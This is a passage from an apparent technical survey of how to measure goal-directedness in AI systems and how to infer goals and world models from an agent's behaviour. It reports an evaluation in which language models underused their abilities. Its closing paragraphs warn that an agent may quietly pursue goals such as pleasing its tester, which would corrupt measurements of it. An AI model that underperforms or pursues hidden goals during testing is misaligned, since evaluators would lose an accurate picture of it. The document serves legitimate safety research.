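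*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) contrasts the intentional stance with the *physical stance*, which predicts a system from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. The physical stance works better for a falling stone, because Newton's laws explain why its path is a parabola and "it wants to reach the ground" does not. But the intentional stance can suit even a system that does no planning. For example, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo contains a network that plays well without the program's search. "It wants to win at Go" is a much shorter description of this network than a mechanical one, which would be mostly a long list of seemingly arbitrary weights.

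Quantifying Dennett's idea requires choosing a baseline to compare the goal-based prediction with, such as a random guess or a mechanical description. This choice greatly affects the result.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) compare the goal-based prediction with a random guess. Suppose the delivery robot reaches a junction where the office is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the robot can see which. The candidate goal is a utility function that gives 1 for turning towards the office and 0 for turning away.

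A goal does not determine how competently a system pursues it, so the measure uses a range of model policies, one for each average utility that the robot could achieve. Each model achieves its average utility while choosing as randomly as possible otherwise, which avoids building in any further assumptions. At the junction, the models are simple: each turns the right way with some probability q. *Maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, is the score of whichever model best predicts the robot:

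MEG = max over models of E[ Σ log₂ (model's probability for the action taken ÷ probability under random choice) ]

The sum runs over the robot's decisions, and the average is over what the robot actually does. If it turns the right way with probability p, the best model has q = p, and the score is

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A robot that always turns towards the office scores 1 bit. The score falls to 0.53 if it does so 90% of the time, to 0.28 at 80%, and to 0 if it chooses at random. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their figures for 100% and 80% are 0.69 and 0.19.) A robot that always turns left also scores 0. Its behaviour is perfectly predictable, but it turns towards the office only half the time, so knowing the goal does not help to predict its behaviour.

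A robot that always turns away from the office also scores 1 bit, because one can predict its behaviour perfectly by assuming that it acts against the goal. If the difference matters, one can make such scores negative.

MacDermott and colleagues prove several properties of the measure:

- Adding a constant to the utility function, or multiplying it by any number except zero, does not change the score.
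- The score is never negative, and it cannot exceed the sum of log₂ (number of options) over all decisions. A policy reaches this maximum if it is the only optimal policy, or the only worst one. If several policies are optimal, following one of them is weaker evidence of a goal.
- A system scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect.
- If a decision affects a later outcome only through an earlier one, the system scores at least as high for goals about the earlier outcome as for goals about the later one.

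The last property means that a tester does not have to wait for distant consequences. If a robot can affect the state of a building next week only by affecting the building's state tomorrow, and it is strongly directed at next week's state, it must also appear strongly directed at tomorrow's. But a robot with a high score for tomorrow's state may be completely indifferent to next week's.

### Computing the score

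In a Markov decision process, every model policy has the same form. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × the action's value), where β measures how reliably it picks better actions. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches the optimal policy. For a known utility function, the algorithm is:

1. Start with any β.
2. Work backwards from the last decision to find the value of each action in each state, assuming that later choices follow the same imperfect rule.
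3. Compare the average utility of the model with that of the observed policy. Raise β if the observed policy does better, and lower it if the model does.
4. Repeat until the two match, then calculate the score.

The model's predictive accuracy has a single peak as β varies, so the procedure cannot stop at the wrong value. For the robot that turns the right way 90% of the time, the procedure gives a β of about 2.2.

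If the utility function is unknown, one can search a class of utility functions, such as those a small neural network can represent. The score is then the highest that any function in the class achieves. The algorithm searches for it by adjusting the network's weights together with β, but it may get stuck below the maximum, so its result is only a lower bound on the score.

MacDermott and colleagues tried both algorithms on CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along the top row between the start and the goal. Wind pushes the agent an extra square towards the cliff 30% of the time. They varied the number of squares that counted as the goal and scored an optimal policy each time:

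| Goal squares | Score for the actual reward | Best score found for any utility function of position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

An easier goal generally lowers the score for the actual reward, because more policies achieve it and success is weaker evidence of goal-directedness. The scores in the last column stay high because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal that includes only those squares predicts the policy better. In principle, the last column should never be lower than the middle one, since the search could find the actual reward. The first row therefore shows how far the search can fall short of the best score.

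They also scored policies that made mistakes at a fixed rate. With mistakes on 10% of moves, the score for the actual reward was only 2.4, and at 50% it was 0.2. The scores from the wider search were 26.1 and 2.9. These policies probably score so low because the measure's models rarely make mistakes that lose a lot of reward, while a policy with a fixed error rate makes mistakes as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. A low score can therefore reflect the kind of mistakes a system makes as well as their number.

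### Agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues compare goals with mechanical descriptions. A *device* is a rule that maps what the system has seen and done to its next action. An *agent* is a goal, combined with the assumption that the system usually takes the best action for achieving it. The observer gives the two kinds of explanation equal probability at first and then applies Bayes's rule:

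P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the average probability that the agent hypotheses gave to the observed actions, and D is the same for the device hypotheses.

In the experiments, a triangle moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Devices could react to the square ahead and to their last move, which allows about 10¹⁴ rules. Agents could have any of the four balloons as their goal and make mistakes at any rate. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device explanation by more than a hundred million to one. When it went straight to a balloon, they favoured the agent explanation by about 900 to one. They also favoured the agent explanation when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, because the route was hard enough that a triangle without a goal was unlikely to complete it, even clumsily. The method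 has no third category, so it gave a triangle that moved at random for 100 steps a 92% probability of being a device.

In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The observer strongly favoured the device explanation when it considered only agents with fixed goals, but favoured the agent explanation just as strongly when it allowed for agents that occasionally switch goals.

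A general version would weight every possible device and goal by the length of its shortest program. But a device's program can contain a general-purpose planner and a goal, so describing an agent as a device makes the description longer by at most the length of the planner, which is fixed. Penalising computing time counts against devices that contain a planner, but then almost everything may look like an agent, because agent hypotheses are not penalised for their planning. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the penalty for complicated goals.

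### How hard the performance is to match

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, proposes a measure based on how rare it is to perform equally well. As set out in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), it is, roughly,

(length of the shortest program that does at least as well) − (length of the shortest description of the goal and the prior beliefs)

for whichever goal and beliefs make this difference largest. Both lengths are in bits. Someone who generated programs at random would need about 2ⁿ attempts to hit on a particular one of n bits, so the first term measures rarity. A variant uses the probability that a randomly generated program does as well.

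Suppose that no program shorter than 900 bits can deliver parcels as well as the robot, and that describing the goal of delivery and suitable beliefs about the building takes 200 bits. Subtracting the second number from the first gives the robot a score of at least 700 bits. The trivial utility function that rewards a system for doing exactly what it does doesn't produce a high score. Only the system's own policy satisfies that function, so the first number is large, but describing the function takes about as many bits as describing the policy, and the subtraction leaves almost nothing.

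A policy's score cannot be much higher than the length of its shortest program. Perfect chess therefore gets a low score, because a short program can play it by examining every possible game, although no computer could ever finish running that program. Kosoy expects to replace program length with a measure that takes computing resources into account. The present version is also uncomputable, and some of its basic properties are still conjectures, including that most randomly generated policies score low. The measure is useful for thinking about what agency might be, but nobody can yet apply it to a real system.

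### Changing what actions do

A system's behaviour can fit a goal by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for stopping the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. The paper defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

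The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and it slips in the opposite direction a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. By going right, the mouse gets the cheese in 70% of trials (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). An experimenter can change the odds so that the cheese is usually on the left, or make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slips in the opposite direction. If the mouse wants the cheese and learns of either change, it will go left.

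The change has to last for many trials, or the experimenter has to inform the system of it in some other way. If someone moves the cheese once, after the mouse has settled on a habit, the mouse's failure to respond shows only that it did not know the cheese had moved. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an algorithm can use the results of such experiments to identify which variables are decisions and which are the objectives those decisions serve.

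Most networks trained by reinforcement learning fail this test, because their weights are fixed after training and they keep following the same policy. The training process passes, since it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. Language models are a less clear case, because their weights are fixed too, but they can often change their behaviour when told that a tool now works differently.

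One weakness of this test is that it gives a yes or no answer instead of a degree. Another is that someone must label certain variables as *mechanisms*, which determine how the other variables affect one another (the slipperiness of the ice, for example). MacDermott and colleagues point out that one can describe the same situation with or without these labels, and that the algorithm finds an agent only when the labels are included.

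### Verdicts on a thermostat

Suppose a thermostat decides once an hour for a day whether its heater should be on or off. It turns the heater on in the 12 hours when the room is too cold and off in the 12 hours when it is too warm. If the other choice would always have taken the room further from 20 degrees, the thermostat's MEG for the goal of keeping the room near 20 degrees is 24 bits, the highest score for 24 two-way decisions.

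Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat "on the knife edge", because the reactive rule and the goal are about equally simple. The formulas from their grid experiments give a similar answer. The device hypotheses must account separately for the responses to cold and warmth, and they give the day's decisions a probability of 1/13 × 1/13, or 1/169. The goal of staying near 20 degrees, with an unknown rate of mistakes, gives them a probability of 1/25. If the observer considers only this goal, the thermostat is 87% likely to be an agent. If this goal is one of ten equally likely goals and the other nine fit badly, the probability drops to about 40%.

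The thermostat scores close to zero on Kosoy's measure because its rule takes so few bits to write down. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, since it would not adapt if the heater started to cool the room. They count the thermostat together with its designers as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room.

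The thermostat scores so high on MEG because it is compared with random choice, and its behaviour is far from random. It scores much lower when compared with a simple rule or a short program. The rewiring that Levine suggested also leaves the MEG score unchanged. A thermostat connected to an air conditioner makes the worst choice every hour and still scores 24 bits. The signed version would distinguish the two cases, because the score would change from 24 to −24.

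The causal test addresses the more useful question for safety, because people most need to predict a system when its situation has changed. MacDermott and colleagues accept that their score may not carry over to new conditions, and suggest recomputing it after deliberate changes to the environment. This would measure the degree of goal-directedness while keeping the causal test's ability to rule out accidents, although nobody has yet worked out the details.

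### Does the measure depend on the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue, partly from Dennett's own view, that such measures capture only how well a model fits a system. If only predictive success justifies attributing a goal, then several attributions can be equally justified, each useful in its own context. A high score for one of them then does not reveal a hidden property of the system.

They illustrate the problem by replacing the mouse's cheese with a black hole, which swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. If the model records only whether the mouse ends up in the hole, its MEG is 0, because every policy achieves the same result. But if the model also records the mouse's direction, a mouse that always goes left can get the highest possible score. The score therefore depends on which variables the modeller chooses, even when the mouse's behaviour is the same.

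MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for some goal about its own actions, so they see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. Leaving out a variable can also lower the score. If people keep turning the thermostat's dial, no fixed preference about temperature predicts the thermostat's behaviour well, and the analyst has to include the dial setting among the variables. Two nearly identical policies can also get very different scores if their first moves take them to different parts of the environment. They therefore describe MEG as the evidence that a set of variables provides about goal-directedness, and warn that a policy may have goals even when those variables provide no evidence of them.

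A good reply to the objection is that the measure's reference class is explicit. Each score is defined for a particular policy, environment, set of variables and class of utility functions, and anyone who uses the same ones will get the same number. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, and we can still measure it. Rajcic and Søgaard accept much of this. They do not consider the measures misguided, and mainly ask researchers to state their assumptions prominently and use the methods only in suitable settings.

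Observers are also less free than the objection suggests, because some choices lead to better predictions than others. When the triangle changed balloons, the hypothesis that agents sometimes switch goals gave its path a far higher probability than the single-goal or device hypotheses did. But being open about the reference class does not help if a system is pursuing something that nobody thought to include. This case matters most for safety, so a low score alone should not reassure anyone.

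### Whether language models use the abilities they have

A system may also fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability. Suppose the delivery robot turns the wrong way at 10% of junctions because its camera misreads the signs there. Its MEG is 0.53 if the model records where the office really is, and 1 if the model records what the camera registers, because the robot always follows its camera.

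Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate ability from effort by defining goal-directedness as

(actual performance − random performance) ÷ (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance)

The robot with the poor camera scores (0.9 − 0.5) ÷ (0.9 − 0.5) = 1, because it does as well as it can. A second robot can read every sign but carelessly picks a side at random at one junction in five. It also goes the right way 90% of the time, but it scores only (0.9 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. A score above 1 would mean that the testers had underestimated the system's abilities.

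They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower. It could measure each block any number of times, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, so taking several readings gave a better estimate than taking one.

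To find out how tall a tower a model could build, they asked it only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations in which they added errors of this size to the true heights and stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average height of these towers is what the model would achieve if it estimated heights as carefully as it had when that was its only task. They compared this average with the heights of the towers the model actually built and of towers made from two random blocks.

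The other three tasks involved dividing the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the first, the model was given the heights and only had to name the best division. In the second, it also had to build the towers, while the program replaced 20% of the model's actions with random ones and inserted distracting passages from Wikipedia 20% of the time. In the third, it had to measure the blocks as well. Everitt and colleagues ran each model 30 times on every task and subtask with three, four and five blocks, and left out the occasional run that a model failed to finish.

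Most models did not make full use of their abilities, especially when a task involved measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their results on the measuring tasks did not differ significantly from full goal-directedness. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them.

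Goal-directedness also differed from performance. No model was perfect at planning and building towers, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored very high for goal-directedness on that task because they built as well as they had in a separate test of building alone. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower because they were nearly perfect at building alone but did no better than the other models on the combined task.

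To check whether longer conversations alone could explain the drop, Everitt and colleagues gave the Gemini models the subtasks one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they tackled the whole task themselves. Judging from the logs, models also nearly always understood how to approach the tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer did not matter made them worse, but even the encouraged model fell far short of what it could have achieved.

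The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Apart from some of the Gemini models, the order was also similar for two simpler signs of persistence, namely how readily a model rebuilt a tower that kept falling down and how many times it measured a block when that was its only task. This suggests that goal-directedness is partly a stable trait of a model. But every task used the same simple world of blocks, and Everitt and colleagues want hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains. All eight models also date from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

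The scores measure goal-directedness only towards the goal in the prompt. Developers may also train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, and a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing those other goals effectively. A full score is also not always desirable. Everitt and colleagues note that many ethical principles require goal-directedness to be partial. For example, it is good to make money, but not by fraud.

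*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests a language model agent first on standard measures of ability and then in altered versions of its environment. The agent's goal-directed behaviour survived changes that left the task equally difficult, and it coped with tasks that required an intermediate goal. However, it was affected by harder tasks and by irrelevant cues that looked like goals. An agent that can be distracted by such cues may seem much less goal-directed in a cluttered environment than in a tidy test environment.

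## Recovering goals and world models from behaviour

A measure of goal-directedness scores a policy against goals that someone has already thought of. An investigator can also infer a system's goal, or what it has learned about its environment, from its behaviour and some additional information. Richens and colleagues describe three related problems. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the goal from a world model and a policy. Their theorem covers the third problem, inferring the world model from the goal and the policy.

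### Inferring a goal from a known world model

Suppose the delivery robot is again choosing between the short route past the stairs and the long route. An observer knows how often the robot falls and wants to infer f, the utility it assigns to a fall. The observer sets the utility of a quick delivery at 10 and of a slow one at 8. If the robot takes the long route when one in ten trips past the stairs ends in a fall, then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × f must be less than 8, so f is below −10, but it could be −11 or −1,000.

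The observer can narrow this down by changing the risk, for example by putting down mats. If the robot switches to the short route once the risk drops below one in fifteen, f must be −20, because no other value makes the two routes equally good at that risk.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes two well-known kinds of ambiguity in such inferences. The first is harmless. It arises because the zero point and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, which is why the observer could pick the numbers 10 and 8. The second arises because many utility functions fit the choices an agent makes in a single environment, as −11 and −1,000 did. An observer can remove this second ambiguity by watching an optimal agent in enough different environments.

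The first algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published in 2000, searched for the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Most researchers now use a maximum entropy method, which assumes that the agent usually picks better actions but sometimes errs. The model policies in MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness behave the same way. The method can handle occasional mistakes, but it misinterprets systematic ones as preferences. If someone wants to be at work by nine but underestimates the journey every morning, the algorithm will infer a preference for being late. Some researchers have built in specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, but this works only if they know which biases to expect.

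### When the goal and the planner are both unknown

Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer can infer without assuming anything about how rational the agent is. Their observer knows the environment and the agent's entire policy, so watching the agent would reveal nothing more. The observer does not know the reward function R or the *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's biases and false beliefs. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

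Every policy has at least three compatible explanations:

- The agent is a fixed reflex. Its planner produces π whatever the reward function is, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- The agent maximises R, where R gives 1 to the action that π takes in each state and 0 to every other action. Its planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent minimises −R. Its planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

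The second explanation uses the same construction as the utility function that makes any behaviour optimal. The third reverses the sign of both the reward and the planner, which leaves the behaviour unchanged. Any explanation can be reversed in this way. For example, a sensible explanation of a person's behaviour might be that they want to be healthy and pursue health imperfectly. The reversed explanation is that they want to be ill but act against that goal, and so do exactly the same things. An AI assistant that accepted the reversed explanation would try to make them ill.

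The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function, and argue that this does not help:

1. Given any compatible pair, one can get the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. This takes very little extra code, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
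2. Given the policy, one can construct each of the three explanations above with very little extra code. All three are therefore close to the minimum length.
3. A sensible explanation has to contain more than the policy does, because it must separate what the person wants from their mistakes. For example, people will pay different amounts for goods after thinking about an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of their social security number. A full account would specify how far the number shifts each price, and why it seems to matter more for chocolate than for wine.

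The first two steps depend on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation has the shortest code. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. They present the third step as a conjecture. Their main evidence is that people from different cultures, and even the same person on different occasions, disagree about what is rational, which suggests that behaviour alone does not settle the matter. Even if the conjecture is false, the mirror image is about as simple as the sensible explanation, so a preference for simplicity cannot choose between them.

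A wrong guess about what a person wants can lead to high regret. Whatever policy an assistant follows, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour would give that policy at least half of the largest possible regret. Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless. People do it all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. An algorithm needs some of these assumptions too, and it cannot learn them from behaviour alone.

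An AI system's training or internal workings may give investigators evidence about its planner. The theorems about recovering world models instead assume that the investigator knows the goal and that the system is good at achieving it.

### Switch points

The *good regulator theorem*, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, is a well-known early version of the idea that a competent system must contain a model of its surroundings. They titled their paper "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", but proved a weaker result. Under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its system as predictable as possible chooses its action as a fixed function of the system's state. Conant and Ashby counted this function as a model, but as Richens and colleagues point out, it could prescribe the same action in every state.

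In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a more precise result by looking at the points where an agent's decision changes. Levine illustrates the method with a choice between two treatments. Suppose a disease has two types that look the same. Treatment A cures 80% of cases of the first type and none of the second, while treatment B cures 60% of the second type and none of the first. An AI system knows the share α of patients with the first type, and its goal is to cure as many patients as possible. Treatment A cures 0.8α of all patients and treatment B cures 0.6(1 − α). These are equal when α is 3/7, so a good system prescribes B below that share and A above it.

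An investigator who knows nothing about the treatments can vary the share and watch for the switch. A switch at 3/7 means that the first cure rate is (4/7) ÷ (3/7), or 4/3, times the second. This gives only the ratio, since cure rates of 40% and 30% would put the switch at the same share.

The investigator can find the rates themselves by mixing in cases with a known result. Suppose all the ordinary patients have the first type, and the investigator adds patients who are certain to respond to B and not to A. The system is given the proportions but cannot tell the patients apart. If it switches from B to A when ordinary patients make up 5/9 of the total, treatment A must cure (4/9) ÷ (5/9) of them, which is 80%.

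Richens and Everitt extend this method to whole networks of causes. The investigator fixes every variable except one and uses switch points to estimate the probability of each value of the free variable. If these probabilities change when the investigator fixes another variable at a different value, that variable is a direct cause of the free one. If the agent has zero regret throughout, its choices determine the causal graph and the joint probabilities of all the variables that influence its utility. If its regret is at most δ, errors in the estimated probabilities grow in proportion to δ while δ is small, and the investigator may miss weak causal links.

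The theorem assumes a very adaptable agent, whose regret stays low when someone fixes, shifts or flips any of the variables in the environment, hides some of the agent's observations, or chooses randomly among such changes. The agent knows what the change is but cannot retrain. The best decision must also depend on the state of the environment. "Almost all" environments qualify. One exception is an environment with a variable that affects only the spread of outcomes, and not their average, because that variable makes no difference to an agent that maximises the average.

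Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its utility. This fits classification and diagnosis but excludes the delivery robot, because each move changes where the robot will be next. They make the assumption mainly to simplify the proofs and expect to be able to drop it. They tested the method on simulated agents in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables, and showed that it could recover the causal networks from the agents' choices.

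The converse also holds. Someone with an approximate causal model can work out low-regret policies for all these changes, so learning to adapt requires the same information as learning the causes. This limits what training can achieve. Suppose an AI system learns to diagnose a disease from records of patients and their symptoms. If the records fit "the disease causes the symptom" and "the symptom causes the disease" equally well, no training method can use them to produce a system that is sure to work on a ward where every patient has taken a drug that suppresses the symptom.

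### Either-or goals

The 2025 theorem of Richens and colleagues covers agents that act over many steps. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can observe them all and get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change. The agent has at least two actions and never chooses at random. Its failure rate is at most δ on every goal of *depth* up to n, meaning one with at most n successive sub-goals.

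A goal can include alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. A competent maintenance robot with this goal will attempt whichever is more likely to succeed, so its choice contains information about the probabilities of success. Richens and colleagues use such choices to recover those probabilities.

Suppose a delivery robot's gripper picks up a cup on 70% of attempts, and an investigator wants to estimate this rate from the robot's choices. The investigator tells the robot to make 20 attempts and lets it choose whether success means at most r pickups or more than r. The robot must commit to one of these with its first action. If r is 13, it should choose "more than 13", which has a 61% chance of success. If r is 14, it should choose "at most 14", which has a 58% chance. If the robot's choice switches when r reaches 14, this suggests a pickup rate of about 14 in 20,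 or 70%.

An agent with some regret may switch a little too early or too late. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each recovered transition probability P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is about 0.105 at depth 51 and 0.053 at depth 201. Even agents that often fail must have learned a lot if they can pursue long enough goals. With a failure rate of 0.9, an agent only has to succeed a tenth as often as the best policy, but the bound at depth 5,001 is still about 0.03.

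The bound is less informative about rare events. For a transition probability of 0.01, a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 51, the bound is about 0.02, twice the probability. The theorem therefore allows a generally competent agent to have learned nothing about a one-in-a-hundred accident, and such accidents are often what people most want to know about.

To test the method, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour in it, using longer records to produce more competent agents. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's assumptions. The average error in the recovered probabilities was still low, and shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent's average regret stayed below a fixed level. This is encouraging, but the environment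 was tiny compared with those modern AI agents work in.

The result does not extend to agents with purely immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is optimal, its policy implies only that each transition probability lies between 0 and 1. If the robot has to get through a door on its next move, it needs to know only which of two doors is more likely to open. It will make the same choice whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1.

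Succeeding at many goals requires less causal knowledge than adapting to changes in the environment. If the delivery robot knows how often a wet floor and glare on its camera occur together, it can plan well without knowing which causes the other. But if someone fits an anti-glare filter, the robot needs to know that removing the glare does not dry the floor.

Richens and colleagues conclude that developers cannot avoid the problem of world modelling by training agents directly on tasks. If nobody can learn how some part of the world works, no agent can be reliably competent at long tasks there, at least until it has had a chance to learn while doing them.

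### Random choices, hidden states and uneven skills

Real agents often choose at random and rarely observe their whole environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. The failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that knows nothing can achieve at least half of the best possible success rate by tossing a coin at every either-or choice. The guarantee is also weaker. In the example with a transition probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.19 at depth 51 and 0.08 at depth 201.

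The same bounds hold when the agent cannot observe the state, even if every state looks identical to it. Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive and explains that the goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without realising it. There is also no time limit, so after its first action the agent can do no better than wander at random until it has made enough attempts. It needs knowledge only to choose which alternative to commit to at the start. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent that could not tell any states apart would not need to know the underlying probabilities. Penalising slow agents might also make the result false. The theorem therefore supports a narrower conclusion about agents with poor sensors than its title suggests.

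Cifuentes also finds simpler questions that work for agents that do not choose at random. The investigator asks the robot to achieve either r successful pickups in a row or s failures in a row. If the robot's pickup rate is 70%, three successes have probability 0.34 and one failure has probability 0.3, so it should choose the successes. Four successes have probability only 0.24, so it should prefer the single failure to those. From these two choices, the investigator can infer that the pickup rate is between 0.68 and 0.72. The error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than in the original theorem, and the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals.

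A single failure rate for all goals is still a strong assumption, because small shortfalls accumulate. If an agent does each step of a task 99% as well as possible, its chance of completing 70 steps in a row is about half of the best achievable. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that an agent that has no memory and is not optimal will exceed any given failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal. This is consistent with the 2025 theorem, which sets a maximum depth. But poor performance in one part of the environment can invalidate the guarantee for all of it, even if that part is irrelevant to the task. Success at a web task, for example, may depend mainly on logging in or submitting a form.

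Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time. They use goals whose best achievable success rate depends only on that transition, and prove that the error is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

when δ is below one half. In the same example, this is about 0.043 at depth 51 and 0.034 at depth 201. The second term does not shrink as the goals get deeper, so the 2025 bound is tighter beyond a depth of about 530. Their algorithm also takes the true transition probability as an input and checks whether it falls within the range that the agent's choices imply. This is useful to engineers who have a simulator and want to know which parts of it an agent has mastered, but not to someone trying to learn about an unfamiliar environment from the agent.

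### What an agent must remember

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) replaces the limit on the agent's worst failure with a limit on its average regret. The proofs treat each prediction as a bet. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the floor is wet. An agent that always bets on "wet" wins 80% of the time. One that bets on "dry" a tenth of the time wins 74%, which is a relative regret of 7.5%. Low average regret therefore limits how often an agent can bet the wrong way, except when the odds are nearly even and a wrong bet adds little regret.

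Nayebi recovers the transition probabilities with a low average error when the agent can observe every state, even if the agent chooses at random. The recovered model gives the effects of each action but not what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. For example, how often the robot falls on each route does not determine whether it would have fallen on the short route this morning.

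When some of the state is hidden, Nayebi looks at predictions of future observations instead. Simple bets are not enough to recover these predictions, because an agent should bet on a wet floor whether the probability is 60% or 90%. The investigator can learn more by also offering lotteries with different known chances of winning. If the agent prefers the bet to a 75% lottery but not to an 85% one, it is acting as if the probability of a wet floor were between 75% and 85%. With ten evenly spaced lotteries, the typical error is at most 0.05 for an agent that always chooses correctly and at most 0.15 for one with an average regret of 1%.

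The same reasoning shows when an agent needs memory. Suppose the robot is in front of a closed door, and the floor behind the door is 80% likely to be wet if a cleaner went in earlier and 20% likely if not. The robot sees the same door in both cases. If the two cases are equally common and the robot remembers nothing that distinguishes them, it will win half of its bets on average, whatever it does. It could have won 80% by remembering whether a cleaner went in, so its relative regret is 37.5%. A robot with lower regret must remember something that helps distinguish the two cases.

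Nayebi derives several further results from this one. If the tests fall into separate groups, such as questions about floors and questions about lifts, an agent with almost no regret must remember what each group requires. Nayebi calls this "informational modularity", but the theorem doesn't require separate modules, since a single tangled memory containing all the information would also satisfy it. If the right answer to the same question depends on which of several regimes the agent is in, the agent must keep track of the regime. And if two agents do well on the same tests and remember nothing beyond what the tests require, their memories must be the same up to a relabelling. Real agents probably remember much more than that, so the last result is little guide to how similar two AI systems will be.

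All of these conclusions depend on the tests. An agent need not remember a distinction that never affects whether it succeeds.

### Recoverable does not mean represented

These theorems show that an agent's policy contains enough information for an outsider to work out a world model. They do not show that the agent represents this model internally or uses it to plan. Levine and Richens et al. both say this explicitly.

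An investigator could recover an environment's transition probabilities from a lookup table that predicts nothing. Although the 2025 theorem assumes competence at every goal up to some depth, its proof needs only n either-or goals for each transition. The test environment had 20 states and 5 actions, which gives 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. At 50 goals for each combination, there are 100,000 first moves. Engineers could work these out in advance and store them in a table, with another 400 entries for how to get from each state to every other. The table would contain information about the transition probabilities only because the engineers had used a world model to fill it in. As with chess, a table for a vast range of goals would be far too large, so a very general agent is more likely to compute consequences internally, but the theorems do not prove this.

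The recovered model also describes the real environment, which may differ from what the agent believes. The robot whose model assumes that floors are wet one day in a hundred will probably do badly on goals that involve the stairs, so the theorem guarantees nothing about those goals. Richens and colleagues offer a variant for this case, which assumes instead that the agent does well by the standards of its own model. The same algorithm then recovers that model, including its mistakes. The variant assumes from the start that the agent has a model, and the investigator must still know the goal to tell mistaken beliefs from recklessness.

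The investigator sets the goal in these experiments, so it is easier to know than in ordinary use. With an AI agent, the investigator would write the goal into the prompt. But the agent may also pursue other goals, such as finishing quickly or pleasing the tester. Its switch points would then reflect a mixture of goals, and the recovered probabilities would be wrong with no obvious sign of the error.

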